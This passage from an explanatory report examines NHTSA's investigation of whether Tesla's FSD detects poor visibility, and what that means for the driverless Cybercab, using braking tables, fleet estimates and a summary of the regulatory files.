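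The likely form of a recall is easier to predict than whether one will happen. Tesla carried out both 2023 recalls through software updates, and it accepted the larger one within two months of first meeting with ODI about the findings, even though it disagreed with them. A recall of FSD for poor visibility would probably cost Tesla little if a software update were enough, so the company might again accept a recall rather than enter a long dispute. Tesla would have much more reason to fight if NHTSA insisted that it restrict where FSD can drive or add a sensor, and none of these cases shows what would happen then.

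## What the findings mean for cars without a steering wheel or pedals

A recall of FSD might give drivers earlier or louder alerts. Such alerts would not help in the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi, because nobody inside it can take over. If its cameras lose their view, the car has to detect the problem and reach a safe stop by itself.

### The Cybercab and Tesla's robotaxi service

When NHTSA upgraded the visibility case in March 2026, Tesla was still preparing the Cybercab for service. The Environmental Protection Agency certified the car in June. The public filing lists a weight of 3,113 pounds, a 219-horsepower motor driving the front wheels and a 48-kilowatt-hour battery, according to Tesla North's *EPA Just Greenlit Tesla’s Cybercab. Here Are the Specs It’s Been Hiding* (2026). Like Tesla's other current cars, the Cybercab relies on cameras and has no lidar.

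Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in mid-2025 with Model Y cars. On 3 September 2026, Tesla added a small number of Cybercabs and started charging for rides in them. Tesla told NHTSA that it would gradually expand to more vehicles and places, according to the agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

The number of Cybercabs in service in late November 2026 was probably between 518 and 1,107. Hale (2026), in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, reported that Tesla had registered 1,107 cars in the state, 285 of them added in one day, but that riders had logged only 518 of them. Tesla can register a car before it carries passengers, and riders will not have logged every car in service.

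Tesla limits where and when its robotaxis run. In September, a rider's ten-minute trip took 70 minutes because the Cybercab could not use highways, as Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour*. In October, Tesla extended the Austin service by an hour, to 11 p.m. Musk said the service does not run all night because pets, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac", are hard to see in the dark, according to Potter in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*.

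Darkness may fall outside NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility, since cars have headlights. But low contrast makes a grey kitten on grey tarmac hard to detect, just as it does a lorry in fog. Tesla therefore already restricts its driverless service when it does not trust the cameras' view, despite Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions".

### What the car must do without a driver

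In SAE International's automation standard, a "minimal risk condition" is a stable, stopped state in which a crash is less likely than if the trip continued. To reach that state in fog, a Cybercab has to detect that its view is poor, slow down enough to stop within the distance it can still see, find a place out of traffic, and drive there with impaired cameras.

One advantage the car has over a human driver is that it does not need a second or more to move a foot to the brake. The table assumes hard braking on a dry road and software that needs 10 percent of an object's original contrast to detect it. The half-second delay for the automated car is illustrative, because Tesla's figure is not public.

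| Visual range in fog | Distance at which the software detects an object | Highest safe speed if a driver brakes after 1.5 seconds | Highest safe speed if the car brakes after 0.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 59 m | 45 mph | 57 mph |
| 50 m | 29 m | 28 mph | 38 mph |
| 25 m | 15 m | 16 mph | 25 mph |

A driverless car could therefore go faster than a supervised one in the same fog, but only if it can measure the visual range. Suppose a Cybercab is travelling at 35 miles an hour on a city street, and fog cuts the visual range to 25 metres. If the car does not detect the fog and slow down, it will hit a stationary pedestrian at about 27 miles an hour, even if it brakes within half a second of detecting the person. If it has already slowed to 10 miles an hour, it can stop in less than 4 metres.

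Missed detections also become more serious without a driver. If a detector misses 30 of every 100 dangerous minutes, and an attentive FSD driver notices the poor visibility in 24 of those, six remain undetected. In a Cybercab, all 30 remain undetected unless a passenger or a remote employee intervenes.

Tesla could lower the detector's threshold to catch more cases of poor visibility, but this would also cause more false alarms, which are more disruptive in a car without a driver. An FSD driver can glance at the road and ignore a needless warning, whereas a Cybercab might stop. If 500 Cybercabs each drove for ten hours a day, they would drive for a total of 300,000 minutes. A false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent per minute would cause 30 needless stops a day, and a rate of 1 percent would cause 3,000. The car could reduce the disruption by slowing down at the first sign of trouble and stopping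 only if the view kept getting worse.

Remote staff can check a weather report, tell a stopped car when to continue, or send someone to collect it. But they see the road through the car's cameras, so fog that blocks the cameras' view also blocks theirs. In glare, a driver in the seat may see a stopped car that the camera cannot, while a remote operator has only the washed-out image. The remote connection also adds a delay, so a remote operator is a poor substitute for a driver who can take over in the last few seconds before a crash.

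### Why stopping in a live lane is dangerous

A robotaxi that detects the fog and stops where it is avoids hitting anything ahead, but other drivers may hit it from behind. At highway speed in thick fog, many would see it too late to stop. On a city street with a visual range of 50 metres, a driver going 35 mph who responds in 1.5 seconds will stop in time, but one who takes 2.5 seconds will still be going more than 20 mph at impact.

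Stopping on a freeway can lead to a fatal crash. In October 2025, other vehicles hit a stopped Tesla in two fatal freeway crashes, although nobody has linked them to fog. The Toyota at Rimrock was also stationary when the Model Y hit it in low sun.

Hazard lights help because drivers can see a light through fog from farther away than an unlit car. Slowing gradually also gives the traffic behind more time to respond. If the car slows from 35 to 10 miles an hour at a gentle 2 metres per second squared, it takes between five and six seconds and covers about 56 metres. It can then continue at 10 miles an hour to a side street or parking space. Driving 200 metres at that speed takes about 45 seconds, and a faster car could still run into it during that time.

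When the sun shines straight into the Cybercab's cameras, turning onto a side street would often be safer than stopping. Drivers behind are probably also facing the glare and may not see a stopped car, while a change of direction can restore the Cybercab's view at once. The car can calculate the sun's position before a trip, so it could also choose a route that avoids driving into a low sun. Dust clouds can't be predicted in the same way, and one that hides the road within a second leaves no time to look for a side street.

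These problems are easier to manage while the Cybercab stays off highways, because city traffic is slower and there are usually more places to pull over. But if a Cybercab stops, a police officer or passer-by has no steering wheel to move it with. In *Austin first responders train to handle Tesla Cybercabs as severe weather approaches*, Leh (2026) reports that emergency crews in Austin trained in September to handle the cars, with severe weather expected.

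### What the visibility investigation leaves out

EA26002 covers the Model S, Model X, Model 3, Model Y and Cybertruck equipped with FSD Beta or FSD (Supervised). In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA defined the system under investigation as a "partial automation system", a definition that excludes the software that drives a robotaxi with nobody behind the wheel. NHTSA mentioned Tesla's "FSD Unsupervised system" separately in the letter, when it criticised a post that told owners their car could become "your own @Robotaxi under your supervision".

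The investigation may include some of Tesla's Model Y robotaxis, because it covers cars in which FSD has ever been active. But if one crashed in fog while driving unsupervised, the crash would not count as the tenth in the case, because FSD Beta or FSD (Supervised) must have been engaged during or shortly before the impact.

The alleged defect also depends on there being a driver to warn, so NHTSA would have to describe a fault in the Cybercab differently, perhaps as a failure to detect poor visibility and respond safely. Such a case would be simpler in one respect, because Tesla could not blame an inattentive driver. Much of the dispute over FSD is about what the driver could see and whether he or she was paying attention.

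ODI recognised the connection with robotaxis before the service began. In May 2025, NHTSA wrote to Tesla about its plans for Austin and referred to the visibility investigation. It asked how Tesla would keep robotaxis safe in sun glare, fog, airborne dust, rain and snow, according to Sowetan's *US agency asks Tesla to answer questions on Texas robotaxi plan* (2025). NHTSA also asked which parts of supervised FSD the robotaxis would use and what would be different, according to Electrek.

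On 1 July 2025, shortly after the launch, ODI asked Tesla for more information, including the size of the fleet, according to Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025). Tesla's reply is confidential.

### What Tesla has said about shared software

Tesla's public statements suggest that the two systems have much in common. In a statement quoted in the May 2025 letter, Tesla said a ride-hailing service helped it "develop & validate FSD networks" and its "remote assistance operations". This is good evidence of shared development, but it does not show whether a Cybercab uses the same visibility detector or threshold as a customer's Model Y.

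If the Cybercab uses the same detector as the cars NHTSA studied, the findings on missed detections would apply directly to it, while those on late or quiet alerts would matter much less. An improvement in detection could then benefit both kinds of car. If the robotaxis have a newer detector, the nine crashes are weak evidence of how they perform, since those crashes probably involved older software.

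Tesla has published little about how it keeps its robotaxis' cameras clean, what its remote staff can do, or in what weather it suspends the service. The "improved camera cleaning" in its December 2024 release notes applied to FSD (Supervised). Cleaning matters more in a robotaxi because no driver can wipe a muddy camera between trips.

### The separate audit of the Cybercab's certification

NHTSA is separately investigating how Tesla certified that the Cybercab meets federal safety standards. It opened this audit query, AQ26002, on 3 September 2026, the day the commercial service began. Many of the standards assume a human driver. One requires brakes that the driver operates with a foot control, and the Cybercab has no foot control.

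Tesla maintains that the Cybercab already complies with NHTSA's standards and so needs no exemption, which would limit how many it could build, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). Zoox instead petitioned NHTSA for an exemption and received approval in July, as Stan (2026) reported in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*. NHTSA is working on eight rule changes, including ones on brake pedals, windscreen wipers and mirrors, but said the existing standards remain in force until it finishes.

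A week after opening the audit, NHTSA sent Tesla a formal demand, *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026), with sworn answers due by 30 September. The order requires Tesla to state which standards it considers inapplicable to a car with no driver, and why, and whether it relied on temporary controls to certify the car. If Tesla fitted a steering wheel and pedals for that purpose and then removed them, it must explain how this complies with the law against disabling required safety equipment. Giving false answers or withholding information can lead to up to 15 years in prison.

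*NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) interprets the order as a sign that the agency suspects Tesla cannot defend the certification. The questions are pointed enough to make that plausible, but NHTSA has not announced a conclusion.

Tesla asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA gave it until 30 October. Tesla replied, but the public version of its answer is one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information" (Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*).

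The audit covers compliance with vehicle standards, not how well the Cybercab handles fog. Even if Tesla proved that the car meets every applicable standard, the car might still fail to notice that its cameras were blinded. One request asks for the limits within which the cars operate, including environmental conditions, so NHTSA should learn from the answer whether Tesla treats fog, dust or glare as a reason not to drive.

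A third file concerns how the robotaxis drive. On 9 October, ODI began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's Model Y and Cybercab robotaxis exceed speed limits in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four reports and no crashes. The petition does not concern visibility, but anyone could file a similar one about driving in fog.

| File | Vehicles | Subject |
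|---|---|---|
| EA26002 | 3,203,754 cars with FSD Beta or FSD (Supervised) | Whether FSD detects poor visibility and warns the driver |
| AQ26002 | About 1,000 Cybercabs | How Tesla certified compliance with safety standards |
| DP26010 | About 1,000 Model Y and Cybercab robotaxis | Alleged speeding in school zones |

### Robotaxis in bad weather

No crash of a Tesla robotaxi in fog, dust or glare appears to have become public. A Cybercab lost a door panel in a crash in Philadelphia, where Tesla has no permit to run robotaxis, but *Tesla Cybercab loses its entire door panel in a Philadelphia crash* (Lambert, 2026) reported that it was unclear who was at fault. *Tesla's Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (Insurance Journal, 2026) described problems with the service before the Cybercab joined it, but neither report provides evidence about visibility.

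The lack of known crashes is weak evidence of safety because the robotaxis had driven so little. According to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*, Tesla's fleet reached one million miles without supervision around the time the Cybercab launched, while Waymo was about 200 million miles ahead. If 1 percent of Tesla's miles were in poor visibility, the fleet had driven only 10,000 miles in those conditions. Even with no crashes in those miles, the true crash rate could be as high as one per 3,300 miles at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Manually driven Teslas have about one major collision per two million miles.

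Waymo's cars carry radar and lidar as well as cameras. Radar still works in thick fog, so it gives the car some information for a safe stop and a way to check whether the cameras are missing something. This is an advantage over a Cybercab, but it does not establish how much safer Waymo is in fog, because the companies have not published comparable results and radar alone cannot provide all the information a car needs to park at a kerb.

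Even with extra sensors, Waymo has also had to suspend service in bad weather. On 18 November 2026 it stopped driving in San Francisco, the Peninsula and the South Bay during a powerful storm, and said it would resume when road conditions improved. The day before, state regulators had barred its cars from California freeways after a series of safety incidents, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). The suspension shows that a company can keep a driverless fleet off the road when conditions are too difficult, without relying on each car to recognise the danger. Because the storm flooded streets, the suspension does not show how Waymo's sensors cope with fog.

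Tesla can do the same while it operates the cars itself. This may be harder once other people own them. Tesla aimed to deliver the first Cybercabs to customers by the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026). An owner who wants to get home may object if Tesla disables the car because fog is forecast. A citywide forecast will also miss a local fog bank.

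Tesla has also promised unsupervised FSD in customers' cars in 2027, as Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*. Those cars would still have a steering wheel and pedals, but the person behind the wheel might be reading or asleep when the cameras lost their view. NHTSA aims to finish the visibility analysis in September 2027, so Tesla could remove the need for supervision in some of the cars under investigation before the agency decides whether FSD warns drivers in time.
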